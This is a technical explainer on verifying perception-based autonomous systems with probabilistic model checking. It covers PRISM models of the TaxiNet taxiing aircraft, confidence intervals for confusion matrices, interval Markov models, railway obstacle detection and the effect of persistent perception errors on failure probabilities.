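A model checker takes the same information in its own input language. A PRISM model starts with a keyword for its type (`dtmc` for a discrete-time Markov chain), declares its variables, and then lists commands. Each command has a condition to the left of an arrow and one or more updates, with their probabilities, to the right. A prime marks the new value of a variable.

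The following lines simplify part of the TaxiNet model. Headings and actions use 0 for straight, 1 for left and 2 for right. Position 0 is the centre. A value of −1 means the aircraft has broken a requirement.

```
[] pc=1 & he=2 -> 0.377:(he_est'=0)&(pc'=2)
                + 0.107:(he_est'=1)&(pc'=2)
                + 0.516:(he_est'=2)&(pc'=2);
[] pc=2 & cte_est=0 & he_est=1 -> (a'=2)&(pc'=3);
[] pc=3 & k<N & he=2 & a=1 -> (he'=0)&(k'=k+1)&(pc'=0);
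[] pc=3 & k<N & he=2 & a=2 -> (he'=-1);
```

The first command encodes one row of the heading matrix. When the true heading `he` is to the right, it sets the estimated heading `he_est` to straight, left or right with the probabilities from the test images. The second command is one of the controller's nine cases, in which the aircraft turns right if TaxiNet's estimates are "centre" and "left". The last two commands describe the aircraft's dynamics. An aircraft pointing right straightens if it turns left and breaks the heading limit if it turns right.

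The program counter `pc` determines which part of the loop runs at each step. Here it is 0 while the model draws a position estimate, 1 for the heading estimate, 2 for the controller and 3 for the dynamics. One move of the aircraft therefore takes four PRISM steps.

The variable `k` counts the aircraft's moves. It starts at 1 and the model stops when `k` reaches N, so a run with N = 30 contains 29 moves. The hand calculation above corresponds to N = 3. Leaving the taxiway from the centre takes at least three moves, so its probability is zero for N below 4.

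The query for the failure probability is `P=? [F error]`, where "error" stands for either value of −1. PRISM's *Property specification* page gives similar examples, including one with the time limit `F<=100`, which covers only the first 100 time units. In the TaxiNet model, that limit would cover only 25 moves of the simplified code, because PRISM counts its own steps. The model needs no time limit if it includes the counter `k`, because `F` ("eventually") then covers only the time before the run stops. Without a counter or a time limit, PRISM would return 1, as it would for the toy aircraft.

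In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) first assumed perfect perception in a version of this model with three position bins, and confirmed that the controller and dynamics then never fail. Any failure probability must therefore come from the perception errors. An analyst who skips this check could blame the network for a mistake in the controller.

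### Longer runs

Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the failure probability for longer runs but do not print the values. Continuing the hand calculation with the published counts gives approximately the following:

| Moves | Breaks the heading limit first | Leaves the taxiway first | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.009 | 0.026 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.075 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.079 | 0.18 |
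| 29 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.47 |

After about ten moves, an aircraft that is still safe has about a 2.3% chance of failing on each further move, almost regardless of where it started. The total probability of failure therefore slowly approaches 1.

Watson and colleagues report a failure probability of 0.307 for a longer run of the same system, over 40 steps and with all the test images pooled. This is the highest failure probability among starting distributions in which the aircraft has at least a 0.9 probability of being at the centre and pointing straight ahead. Those distributions include the one in which the aircraft is certain to start there, so its failure probability in that case is at most 0.307.

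The counts in the two separate matrices give a failure probability of about 0.59 over 40 moves, nearly twice the figure from Watson and colleagues. They adapted their PRISM model from the earlier one but estimated position and heading errors jointly, so the gap probably comes mostly from assuming that the two errors are independent. That assumption saves some counting, but it already fitted the image counts poorly.

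### What the computation costs

The size of the network does not affect how much the model checker has to compute, because α replaces the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds at N = 30 for the version of their model with run-time checks, and a similar time for the other versions.

Longer runs take more time to analyze because the counter is part of the state, so the model needs a separate copy of every aircraft state for each value of the counter. Watson and colleagues used PRISM on an ordinary laptop to compute the failure probability from all 15 starting states. This took 7 seconds for 40 steps and 482 seconds for 1,280.

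They also describe a shortcut in which PRISM first computes, for every starting state, the probability that the aircraft will be in each possible state after 20 steps. These probabilities form a matrix. Squaring it gives the matrix for 40 steps, squaring the result gives 80, and six squarings in all give 1,280. Computing the initial matrices for TaxiNet took 80 seconds, and combining them took almost no time. The team's race car model has up to 61,200 combinations of position, heading and elapsed time, and computing its matrices took 361 seconds.

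The number of states depends mainly on how much detail the analyst includes. Each added variable multiplies the number of states by the number of values it can take, so adding four possible speeds to the 15-state TaxiNet model would produce 60 states. If the network's errors also varied with speed, the analyst would need test images for all 60.

Narrower bins have a stronger effect than one might expect. The assumption-generation study by Păsăreanu and colleagues lists the size of the combined controller and dynamics for different numbers of position bins, when perception may report anything at all:

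| Position bins | States |
|---|---|
| 3 | 99 |
| 5 | 261 |
| 15 | 2,151 |
| 51 | 23,859 |
| 101 | 92,709 |

Increasing the number of bins 34-fold, from 3 to 101, increases the number of states more than 900-fold. The model has to represent both the true state and the estimated state, so most of its states are pairs. With 101 positions and three headings, there are 303 possible true states and as many estimates, which makes 91,809 pairs, almost all of the states in the last row.

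An analyst can avoid most of this growth by applying the composition rule before giving the model to PRISM. This folds the estimates into the move probabilities and leaves 304 states, including one for failure. The published models keep the estimate as a variable, which makes them larger but easier to check against a diagram of the system.

Memory in the controller is harder to remove. The TaxiNet controller responds only to the latest report, but a real one might smooth out errors by taking a majority vote over the last three. Each state of the model would then have to include the two previous reports. With 15 possible reports, this could multiply the number of states by 225, or by 81 if the analyst merges the reports that the controller treats alike. The same study adds a monitor that records whether earlier reports have brought the aircraft close to danger. The monitor needs one extra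 PRISM variable, with seven normal values for three position bins and 301 for 101 bins. The team acknowledge that model checking can run into "state-explosion" and propose to contain it by grouping outputs and analysing parts of the system separately.

None of this is a problem for an aircraft with 15 states. A model of a car in traffic would also have to track the position and speed of several other road users, and modelling them would exceed the limits of a model checker long before the size of the car's neural network mattered.

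### Coarse dynamics and the absolute figures

Păsăreanu and colleagues use what they call a "simple discrete model" of the dynamics, and it is heavily simplified. Every turn changes the heading by one bin, or about 23 degrees, and every sideways movement is one position bin, or 3.2 metres. The model leaves out speed, and the same action in the same state always has the same effect. An aircraft pointing right by between 12 and 35 degrees has to roll roughly 5 to 15 metres forward to move 3.2 metres sideways. If each move represents that distance, 29 moves cover roughly 130 to 450 metres, over which the model gives the aircraft a 47% chance of failing.

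This estimate is not credible for the Boeing system because the model's controller receives one report and then commits to an action for the next 5 to 15 metres. A real controller would receive many images over that distance and could correct a bad turn almost as soon as it began. The extra images would also give the network more chances to make mistakes, so it is not obvious from the model alone how far the real figure would differ.

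The three-bin version uses the same network and images, so it directly tests how much the bins matter. Its bins are about 5.3 metres wide, and the aircraft again moves one bin at a time. TaxiNet appears more accurate in this version because wider bins hide small errors. It recognises the centre position 96% of the time, compared with 84% for five bins. But the probability of failing within two moves rises nearly eightfold, from 0.0098 to about 0.077. An aircraft in the right-hand bin is now next to the edge, so one wrong turn followed by one wrong decision to go straight is enough to take it off the taxiway.

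Watson and colleagues say the computed error probabilities of such high-level models "should be taken with a grain of salt". They expect more accurate models to give lower values, and regard the current ones as a way for developers to find trends. This seems right for comparing two networks or two controllers in the same model, provided that the difference remains when the bins are changed. Before using a computed probability as a failure rate, an analyst would need dynamics with a stated time step and speed, bins narrow enough that halving them makes little difference to the result, and enough test images for each bin.

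## Allowing for limited data with probability intervals

Every entry of α is an estimate from a finite set of test images, and another test set of the same size would give slightly different numbers. If the model checker receives a single value for each entry, it returns a single failure probability without showing how far off it might be. Replacing each value with a range lets the checker compute a range for the failure probability.

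### How precisely the images determine α

For independent test images, the usual approximate 95% confidence interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/*n*),

where p̂ is the observed share and *n* is the number of images in the row. Intervals calculated in this way contain the true probability for about 95 test sets out of 100. The formula gives the first three intervals below for TaxiNet. The last row needs a different calculation, explained further on.

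| True state and report | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing straight, reported straight | 4,748 of 7,035 | 0.675 | 0.664–0.686 |
| Far left, reported far left | 101 of 398 | 0.254 | 0.211–0.297 |
| Pointing right, reported left | 211 of 1,972 | 0.107 | 0.093–0.121 |
| Pointing left, reported right | 0 of 2,101 | 0 | 0–0.0014 |

The interval is about ±0.011 for the entry in the row with 7,035 images and about ±0.043 for the entry in the row with 398 images. Halving an interval takes four times as many images. The states at the edge of the taxiway, where mistakes are most dangerous, have the fewest images.

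The third entry has a strong influence on the probability of failing within two moves, which came to 0.0098 in the hand calculation, because this error usually causes the second of two wrong right turns. Moving this one entry to the ends of its interval, and adjusting the probability of a correct report so that the row still adds up to 1, gives

0.2657 × (0.3387 × 0.0934 + 0.0006) ≈ 0.0086

0.2657 × (0.3387 × 0.1206 + 0.0006) ≈ 0.0110.

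The 0.0006 covers the rare reports that place the aircraft left of the line. One uncertain entry therefore moves the result by about 12% in either direction. The interval for reporting "left" when the aircraft points straight ahead moves it by about 3% either way, and the interval for reporting "centre" when the aircraft is in the right bin moves it by about 5%. With all three intervals at their favourable or unfavourable ends, the result ranges from 0.0079 to 0.0119.

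That wider range is no longer a 95% interval. Each of the three intervals has a 5% chance of missing its true value, so the chance that at least one misses could be as high as 15%. TaxiNet's two matrices contain 34 probabilities, and a sound method has to control the chance that any of their intervals misses.

### Errors that never occurred in testing

The formula above fails when the count is zero, because it gives an interval of 0 ± 0. A better approach is to find the highest error rate that could plausibly have produced no errors. If the true rate is *r*, the probability of seeing no errors in *n* independent images is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. For 2,101 images this upper limit is about 0.0014, so an error that TaxiNet never made in testing could still happen as often as about once in 700 images.

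Nine of the 34 cells in TaxiNet's matrices are zero. The two zeros in the far-left row come from only 398 images, so the true rates could be as high as 0.0075.

A zero in the confusion matrix can hide most of the danger in one part of the model. After a wrong left turn, the aircraft is in the left bin and points left. The chain puts the probability of its turning left again and breaking the heading limit at only 0.00006. If TaxiNet reports "right" for 0.0014 of left headings, this probability rises to about 0.00096, or 15 times as much. The total for two moves rises only from 0.0098 to 0.0099, because TaxiNet's frequent errors on the right-hand side contribute much more.

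Zero counts would matter far more for a good network, because most of its error cells would be empty and the limits on unseen errors would make up most of the computed risk. Showing that one kind of error happens less than once in a million images takes about three million independent images without that error.

### FACT: a formula with unknown probabilities

Calinescu, Johnson and Paterson (2016), in *FACT*, describe a model checker that takes counts instead of probabilities. The user declares each row of the confusion matrix as a set of unknown parameters and lists how often each outcome occurred. The tool then works as follows:

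1. PRISM derives an algebraic formula for the probability of the property, with the unknown parameters as variables.
2. The tool computes confidence intervals for the parameters in that formula. Intervals for the same row are simultaneous, meaning that the stated confidence applies to all of them at once.
3. An optimiser finds the smallest and largest values that the formula can take when the parameters stay within their intervals.

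The tool paper's example is an online service whose calls succeed with probability *x*₁ and time out with probability *x*₂. After a timeout, the system tries again with probability 0.1 and otherwise gives up. The probability of never succeeding is therefore 9*x*₂/(10*x*₁ + 9*x*₂). Of 3,872 observed calls, 125 timed out, which gives estimates of 0.032 for *x*₂ and 0.029 for the probability of never succeeding. With an ordinary 95% interval for *x*₂, from 0.027 to 0.038, that probability lies between 0.024 and 0.034.

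When several rows appear in the formula, each needs a higher confidence level than the final result. For an overall level *c* and *m* rows, FACT uses *c* to the power 1/*m* for each row. TaxiNet has five position rows and three heading rows, so an overall level of 95% requires about 99.4% for each. *Formal Verification with Confidence Intervals to Establish Quality of Service Properties* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and Johnson, 2015) developed the underlying theory. An optional search can raise the confidence level for some rows and lower it for others, which narrowed the final interval by up to 14% in that paper's case studies.

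The rule for combining levels requires the rows to be independent. TaxiNet's rows are not quite independent, because the same images supply both the position counts and the heading counts. Dividing the permitted 5% error equally among the eight rows avoids this requirement and raises the level for each row only from 99.36% to 99.38%.

Computing time is a much bigger problem. The service example has two unknown probabilities. The largest case study in the tool paper has 13 and took about five seconds. When Păsăreanu and colleagues applied FACT to TaxiNet, they could not get beyond N = 4, or three moves of the aircraft, within a two-hour limit. PRISM analyses the same model with fixed probabilities at N = 30 in a fraction of a second. The formula grows quickly with the number of moves, and the optimiser has to search over all its variables.

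To get even that far, the team had to drop every transition with a count of zero, which treats unseen errors as impossible. They acknowledge that each of these transitions should be a parameter with zero observations. They compared the full and reduced versions for the heading requirement at N = 3 and found very little difference between the intervals. The full version took 141 seconds and the reduced one 6 seconds. The small difference is consistent with the hand calculation, in which the only zero-count transition that matters in two moves adds about 1% to the result. But the comparison is little guide to longer runs, and dropping the zeros would be unsafe for a more accurate network.

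### Putting the intervals into the Markov model

An interval Markov decision process can be checked without the formula. It gives each transition probability as an interval and can leave some choices open. The model checker works through the states and computes the lowest and highest probability that the property holds, over every permitted combination of probabilities and choices. For long runs, this takes far less computation than FACT's optimisation.

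The toy aircraft shows the effect. In its 100 images from the centre, the network wrongly reported "edge" 10 times, and in its 100 images from the edge it wrongly reported "centre" 20 times. Exact 95% intervals for these two error rates are 0.049 to 0.176 and 0.127 to 0.292. The probability that the aircraft has left the taxiway then has the following ranges:

| Steps | With fixed probabilities | Lowest | Highest |
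|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

Two hundred images are clearly too few to tell whether this aircraft is likely to stay on the taxiway for ten steps.

FACT treats an unknown probability as having one value for the whole run. An interval model lets the worst-case value change from step to step, which allows it to handle longer runs but can make the result wider than the data require.

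Cleaveland and colleagues define their intervals so that a possible transition always has a lower limit above zero, because the model-checking algorithms they use require the set of possible transitions to be fixed in advance. To include an error with a zero count, an analyst has to give it a tiny positive lower limit.

### Intervals that cover a whole bin

More images narrow a confidence interval, but they do not correct for error rates that vary within a bin. If a detector makes more errors at the far end of a bin, and a car is always at that end when it needs to brake, the car is in more danger than the bin's average error rate suggests.

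Cleaveland and colleagues allow for both sources of error. They study a car with an automatic emergency brake and a detector that reports at each moment whether an obstacle is ahead. They build the perception model in three steps.

The first step is to divide the distance to the obstacle, or any other continuous state, into a set of bins *S*. The bins can have equal widths or contain equal numbers of images. They do not have to match the bins in the model of the car's motion, because the interval model can leave open which bin applies where the two sets of bins overlap.

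The second step uses the Clopper–Pearson method to compute a confidence interval for the detection probability in each bin. The method works directly from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in independent trials. It excludes a probability only if that probability would make a count at least as extreme as the observed number of detections very unlikely. The method remains valid for small counts and zeros, and its true confidence is never below the stated level.

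If ε is the permitted chance of error for the whole model, each bin gets an interval at level 1 − ε/|*S*|, where |*S*| is the number of bins. (Cleaveland and colleagues write α for ε, but here α denotes the perception model.) With 20 bins and ε = 0.05, each interval has a level of 99.75%. The chance that at least one of the 20 fails to contain the true probability is then at most 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05. Even for the 225 entries of a joint TaxiNet matrix, this correction would make the intervals only about 1.9 times as wide as separate 95% intervals.

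The third step widens each interval to allow for variation inside the bin. The team fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to all the detection data. For each bin they take the difference between the highest and lowest values of the curve:

δ = max LR(*x*) − min LR(*x*), over all states *x* in the bin.

If the confidence interval runs from *L* to *U*, the widened interval runs from *L* − δ to *U* + δ. Widening by δ is enough because the average detection probability in a bin lies between the lowest and highest values there. If those differ by at most δ, neither is more than δ from the average. This holds wherever in the bin the test images were taken.

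### The guarantee and the assumption behind it

The main theorem concerns safety properties, which a finite run can violate, such as "the car never comes within 5 metres of the obstacle". The model checker computes a lowest and a highest probability of satisfying the property, and the theorem places the real system's probability between them. The statement of the theorem gives no confidence level, but the proof makes clear that the result holds with probability at least 1 − ε. (The inequality in the proof's last line points the wrong way, but the paper derives the bound correctly earlier on.)

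The proof supposes that every widened interval contains all the true detection probabilities in its bin. The model then allows the real car's detection probability at every distance. The motion model must also include every place the car could go next, which standard techniques can ensure. The real car's behaviour is therefore one of the possibilities that the model checker considers. The confidence intervals all hold together with probability at least 1 − ε, so the supposition holds with at least that probability.

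The theorem assumes that the fitted curve varies at least as much within each bin as the real detection probability does. This is a strong assumption because a logistic curve in one variable cannot both rise and fall. Suppose a detector works well at 20 and 30 metres but poorly at 25. The fitted curve would be nearly flat, δ would be close to zero, and the interval would miss the dip. More data would not help, because the curve would still have the wrong shape. The team say that the assumption has largely held in their case studies and leave a theoretical study of it to future work.

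The guarantee is still a clear improvement on a plain confusion matrix. It replaces an unstated assumption that the model covers the real system with an explicit assumption that an engineer can examine, for instance by plotting detection rates in much narrower bins.

### The synthetic braking test

To test the method against a known answer, Cleaveland and colleagues replaced the detector with a random component whose detection probability at distance *x* metres is

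p(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(0.1(*x* − 35))).

This is about 0.18 at 50 metres, 0.5 at 35 metres and 0.95 at 5 metres. The car starts 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. It brakes lightly, fully or not at all, depending on its distance and speed, and never brakes when the detector reports nothing.

The team compared the computed ranges with the share of simulated runs that ended safely. The full method's range contained this share at every bin width they tried. Without the widening step, the range contained it only for very narrow bins. A plain confusion matrix behaved similarly, with even narrower ranges. (It produces a range at all only because the model leaves some of the car's motion open.)

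They also tried smaller amounts of widening. With 70% of δ, the range still contained the true value, so this example did not need the full amount. The ranges for wide bins were very broad, which they acknowledge as a weakness.

This test had almost no chance of violating the theorem's assumption, because the true detection probability was itself a logistic curve. For the same reason, a model built from the fitted curve's confidence interval did almost as well as one that used the true probabilities. The team's later experiment with a real detector in the CARLA driving simulator is a harder test.

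### Choosing the bin width

Narrow bins have few images and wide confidence intervals, while wide bins need more widening. The synthetic detector can be used to work out the trade-off. Suppose there are 100 test images per metre, and the bin is centred on 35 metres, where the detection probability changes fastest. The half-widths below use exact 95% intervals and half the images detected:

| Bin width | Images | From limited data | From widening (δ) | Total |
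|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 20 | ±0.228 | ±0.005 | ±0.233 |
| 1 m | 100 | ±0.102 | ±0.025 | ±0.127 |
| 2 m | 200 | ±0.071 | ±0.050 | ±0.121 |
| 10 m | 1,000 | ±0.032 | ±0.245 | ±0.277 |

The best width here is between 1 and 2 metres. Correcting for the number of bins would make it slightly larger. The best width would be smaller with ten times as much data, and larger far from the steep part of the curve. An analyst can use fewer images by making bins narrow only where the detection rate changes quickly.

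### Why video frames count for less

All the intervals above assume independent test images, but frames from the same video clip are rarely independent. If a shadow on the taxiway causes TaxiNet to misclassify one frame, TaxiNet will probably misclassify the next one too. The second frame adds very little information about how often such shadows occur.

Statisticians account for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent images that would give an equally precise estimate. If *n* images come from clips of *m* frames each, and errors in two frames of the same clip have correlation ρ, the effective sample size is

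*n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

The effective sample size is the number of frames when ρ = 0 and the number of clips when ρ = 1, because the classifier is then either right on every frame in a clip or wrong on every frame. For 100 clips of 100 frames and ρ = 0.5, it is 10,000/50.5, or about 198.

Correlation at this level makes confidence intervals about seven times as wide. If TaxiNet's images came from such clips, the table of intervals would change drastically:

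| Quantity | Independent images | Clips of 100 frames, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry from 7,035 images | ±0.011 | ±0.08 |
| Entry from 398 images | ±0.043 | ±0.3 |
| Upper limit for 0 errors in 2,101 images | 0.0014 | 0.07 |
| Failure within two moves, one entry varied | 0.0086–0.0110 | about 0.003–0.022 |

These figures are rough, especially for the smallest rows, where 398 images would give about as much information as eight independent ones. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume independent images and do not estimate ρ, so the real intervals for TaxiNet could lie anywhere between the two columns.

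The same concern applies to the simulator data of Cleaveland and colleagues, which consist of 181,000 images from only 500 runs. The Clopper–Pearson method treats all the images in a bin as independent trials. If the detector's errors persist within a run, its intervals are too narrow and the theorem's confidence level does not hold.

Adding frames to clips that are already long helps very little. At ρ = 0.5, doubling the length of all 100 clips raises the effective sample size from 198 to 199, while doubling the number of clips raises it to 396. A team with a fixed labelling budget should therefore record many short runs and label a few well-separated frames from each. If the clips already exist, the team can compute each clip's error rate and base the interval on how much those rates differ.

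### Bounding the error rate of a train's obstacle detector

*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning et al., 2023) uses differences between batches of images to bound a network's error rate. The network must detect obstacles on open track for a freight train with no staff on board. The dangerous error is a false negative, where the network misses an obstacle.

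They first analyse the trained network mathematically to divide its possible input images into classes. All the images in a class contain the same types of obstacle and lead to the same correct or incorrect result. They then draw *w* batches of random test images, each large enough to include every known class at least once. If p̄ is the average false-negative rate over the batches and *s* is the standard deviation of the batch rates, the upper confidence limit is

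p̄ + *t* · *s*/√*w*,

where *t* comes from Student's distribution with *w* − 1 degrees of freedom. For 20 batches and 95% confidence, *t* is about 1.73.

No public collection of real railway obstacles existed, so the team illustrate the method with invented figures. They assume ten types of obstacle, at most two obstacles at once, and a false-negative rate of 2%. This gives 55 combinations of obstacles, each with three classes of missed images, or 165 classes with a probability of about 0.00012 each. They assume another 165 classes of false alarms, making 330 error classes in total. On average, it would take about 53,000 random images to hit every error class at least once. Twenty batches of that size, or about a million images, would give an upper limit of roughly 2.02% for the false-negative rate.

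On its own, the batch formula has the same weakness as the simple interval. If no batch contained a false negative, p̄ and *s* would both be zero, and so would the limit. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) therefore adds a separate term for the probability of an undiscovered class of missed obstacles. The more images the researchers test without finding such a class, the smaller this probability can be. They base the calculation on the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many random draws it takes to collect every type of coupon.

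### What the train calculation assumes about several sensors

A false-negative rate of 2% is far too high for a train, so the design combines several detectors. Each module has two channels with separate cameras. One channel uses conventional image processing and the other uses a neural network. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does. The complete system has three modules, and the train stops unless all three agree.

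Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles and that the channels err independently. A module then misses an obstacle with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016, and all three modules miss it with probability 0.0016³, or about 4 × 10⁻⁹. With two obstacles or episodes of degraded images per day, the rate of dangerous misses is about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The tolerable rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour. (For a single module, the paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but its own inputs give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, the value in the later report by Peleska and colleagues.)

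This result depends almost entirely on the channels' misses being independent. If 1% of obstacles were so dark or well hidden that every channel missed them, the rate of dangerous misses would be at least 8 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, over 8,000 times the tolerable rate, however many modules the train had. To meet the target, the channels together may miss at most about one obstacle in 830,000.

The team do propose a test for independence. For each image, they find the pixels that determined each channel's answer, then use a chi-squared test to check whether the two pixel patterns are related. If they are, the network needs retraining or a different structure. This seems the wrong quantity to test, because two channels that work properly should both rely on the pixels showing the obstacle, which would make their patterns related. Two channels can also miss the same dark obstacle even if they rely on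 different pixels elsewhere in the image.

Counting the obstacles that both channels miss would be more direct. If each channel has a 4% error rate, independence predicts about 16 joint misses in 10,000 images, and a much higher count would reveal a shared weakness. This check is practical for two channels, but for the complete system, showing with 95% confidence that joint misses are rare enough would take about 2.5 million independent images of obstacles with no joint misses.

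## Errors that persist and conditions that change

The Markov chain treats successive perception errors as independent. A real network that misses a pedestrian in one video frame will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next, and the confusion matrix contains no information about such runs of errors.

### Five misses in a row

Suppose a car's detector misses obstacles in 10% of frames, and the car crashes if the detector misses an obstacle in five consecutive frames. If the errors are independent, the probability of a crash is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. Now suppose the detector always recognises nine obstacles out of ten and never recognises the tenth, perhaps because it is black and poorly lit. The confusion matrix is the same, but the probability of a crash is 0.1, which is 10,000 times higher.

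Persistent errors can also make a system safer than the model predicts. Suppose the detector raises a false alarm in 10% of frames on an empty road, and a single false alarm within five frames is enough to make the car brake dangerously. If the errors are independent, the probability of dangerous braking over five frames is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. If all the false alarms come from one stretch of road in ten, where the detector raises one in every frame, the probability is 0.1.

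Both results follow from one inequality. Let θ be the network's error rate in a particular encounter, such as one approach to one obstacle. It varies between encounters, and its average, E[θ], is the rate in the confusion matrix. If the errors within an encounter are independent once θ is fixed, the probability of *n* errors in a row is E[θⁿ]. The basic model computes (E[θ])ⁿ instead, and

E[θⁿ] ≥ (E[θ])ⁿ.

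This holds because the curve θⁿ bends upwards, so encounters with a high error rate raise the average of θⁿ by more than encounters with a low error rate reduce it. The basic model therefore understates the probability of *n* errors in a row. It also understates the probability of *n* correct answers in a row, by the same inequality applied to 1 − θ, and so overstates the probability of at least one error.

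The gap can be large even if no obstacle is completely invisible to the detector. If θ is 0.05 in nine encounters out of ten and 0.55 in the tenth, the average is still 0.10, but the probability of five misses in a row is about 0.005, which is 500 times the probability for independent errors.

### Which way a model errs

The direction of the mistake depends on how many errors it takes to cause a failure. The basic model is too optimistic if a failure needs a series of errors, and too pessimistic if a single error is enough. For properties in between, it can be either. Suppose a system fails after two or more errors in five frames. At an error rate of 10%, the probability of failure is 0.08 if errors are independent and 0.1 if they are fully persistent. At 20%, it is 0.26 for independent errors and 0.2 for persistent ones, so the basic model changes from too optimistic to too pessimistic.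 The safest approach for such a property is to compute both extremes.

The taxiing aircraft is one of these mixed cases. Breaking a safety requirement takes at least two wrong decisions, and persistent errors make such combinations more likely. But a run of 29 moves has many opportunities for these combinations, and persistence concentrates the failures in fewer runs.

Probability intervals do not solve the problem. In the interval model of Cleaveland and colleagues, the detection probability depends only on the state of the car. If a large test set puts the miss rate between 9% and 11%, the model's probability of five misses in a row lies between 0.000006 and 0.000016, far below 0.1. More images would narrow this range around the wrong value. Their synthetic test could not have revealed the problem, because the artificial detector made a new random draw at every step.

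### Runs of errors in real detectors

In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) argue that a learned detector is likely to repeat a mistake when it receives very similar input. In their example from KITTI, a public driving dataset, a laser-based detector loses a car for three time steps and then finds it again. The car is far away, and its black surface probably absorbs much of the laser light. False alarms also persist, because most come from stationary features of a place seen from a certain angle.

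The example matters for tracking software, which has to decide after each miss whether the object is still there. Motro and Ghosh assume that the tracker gave the car a 99.9% probability of existing before the misses and that the detector misses a visible car 5% of the time. If errors are independent, three misses of a visible car have a probability of 0.05³, or 0.000125, so the tracker lowers the probability that the car exists to 0.11. If the correlation between errors halves with each time step, three misses are about 55 times as likely, and the probability that the car exists stays at 0.875. Allowing for persistence improved tracking on KITTI with all three detectors they tried, which is indirect evidence that those detectors' errors persist.

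With tracking, many hazards also require long runs of misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception* describes a tracker that drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses. The paper calculates that five more misses lead to a crash.

If errors were independent, the 14 misses in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) would have a probability of 10⁻¹⁴ at a miss rate of 10%, which no amount of testing could support. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety case for perception in automated driving, requires an explicit "linking expression" between the probability of a dangerous sequence and the error rates for single frames. Raising the single-frame rate to the power *n* is one possible linking expression, and it must be justified like any other. The expression can differ between conditions. For instance, rain or snow can shift the reported position of an oncoming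 car in frame after frame, which leads to a wrong speed estimate and a dangerous left turn.

In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) varied how long errors lasted separately from the error rate. They connected the open-source driving software Apollo to a simulator and made a car ahead disappear at random from Apollo's list of objects. They controlled the detection rate, which was the share of time for which Apollo received the car's position, and the average length of the gaps, up to 10 seconds. Collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but higher rates brought no further improvement. The length of the gaps mattered much more. Apollo could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate if the gaps were short.

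In a second experiment, by contrast, frequent, scattered errors were the dangerous ones. Apollo received the correct position of a pedestrian crossing the road in every frame but sometimes treated the pedestrian as a new object. When this happened in about half the frames, Apollo could not estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake. Whether persistent or scattered errors are more dangerous therefore depends on the planning software as well as the safety requirement.

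### Separate models for separate conditions

Lighting is an obvious cause of persistent errors, because an aircraft that starts to taxi in the dark usually stays in the dark. Watson and colleagues built their separate bright and dark matrices for this reason. TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images and only 53.87% of the dark ones.

The types of error also differ between bright and dark images. For an aircraft at the centre and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet gave the correct answer for 964 bright images and reported "centre, pointing left" for 44. In the dark, it gave the correct answer for 499 images and that wrong answer for 621. TaxiNet's poor recognition of aircraft pointing right, which caused most of the risk in the hand calculation, also seems to come mainly from dark images. For an aircraft at the centre and pointing right, the published counts are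 258 correct and 4 wrong in bright light, and 84 correct and 211 wrong in the dark.

The team defines a scenario as a fixed number of steps in one condition. Each TaxiNet scenario lasts 20 steps, and the table gives the failure probability over two consecutive scenarios. The starting condition is the same one used for the earlier pooled figure of 0.307, and it leaves a probability of 0.1 for whichever starting states are worst.

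| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Highest failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 0.030 |
| Bright | Dark | 0.323 |
| Dark | Bright | 0.368 |
| Dark | Dark | 0.551 |
| Pooled | Pooled | 0.307 |

Most of the risk in bright light comes from the 0.1 probability that the aircraft starts at the far right, pointing right. From there it fails with probability 0.221, compared with 0.009 if it starts at the centre, pointing straight ahead. Weighting these by 0.1 and 0.9 gives an overall failure probability of 0.030.

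Pooling the images amounts to choosing bright or dark light at random at every step. The pooled failure probability is ten times too high for a bright run and little more than half the correct value for a dark one, but it is quite close to the average over many runs. TaxiNet's overall heading accuracy of 69.99% implies that about 43% of the images are bright. If 43% of runs were entirely bright and the rest entirely dark, the average failure probability would be about 0.33, compared with 0.307 from the pooled model. The two opposing effects of persistence seem to almost cancel out over 40 steps. A developer who saw only the pooled figure would still miss the simplest safety measure, which is to avoid using the system in the dark.

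### Combining scenarios

To combine different conditions, Watson and colleagues use the 20-step matrices from their shortcut for long runs. They split each one into a summary with two parts, a matrix **A** for ending in each safe state and a vector **b** for failing along the way. For one scenario followed by another, the summaries combine as

(**A**₁**A**₂, **b**₁ + **A**₁**b**₂).

The second part adds the probability of failing in the first scenario to the probability of surviving the first and failing in the second. The paper illustrates this with two safe states. From state 1, the system stays in state 1 with probability 0.6, moves to state 2 with probability 0.2 and fails with probability 0.2. From state 2, it stays in state 2 with probability 0.7, moves to state 1 with probability 0.2 and fails with probability 0.1. Starting from state 1, the probability of failing within two scenarios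 is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

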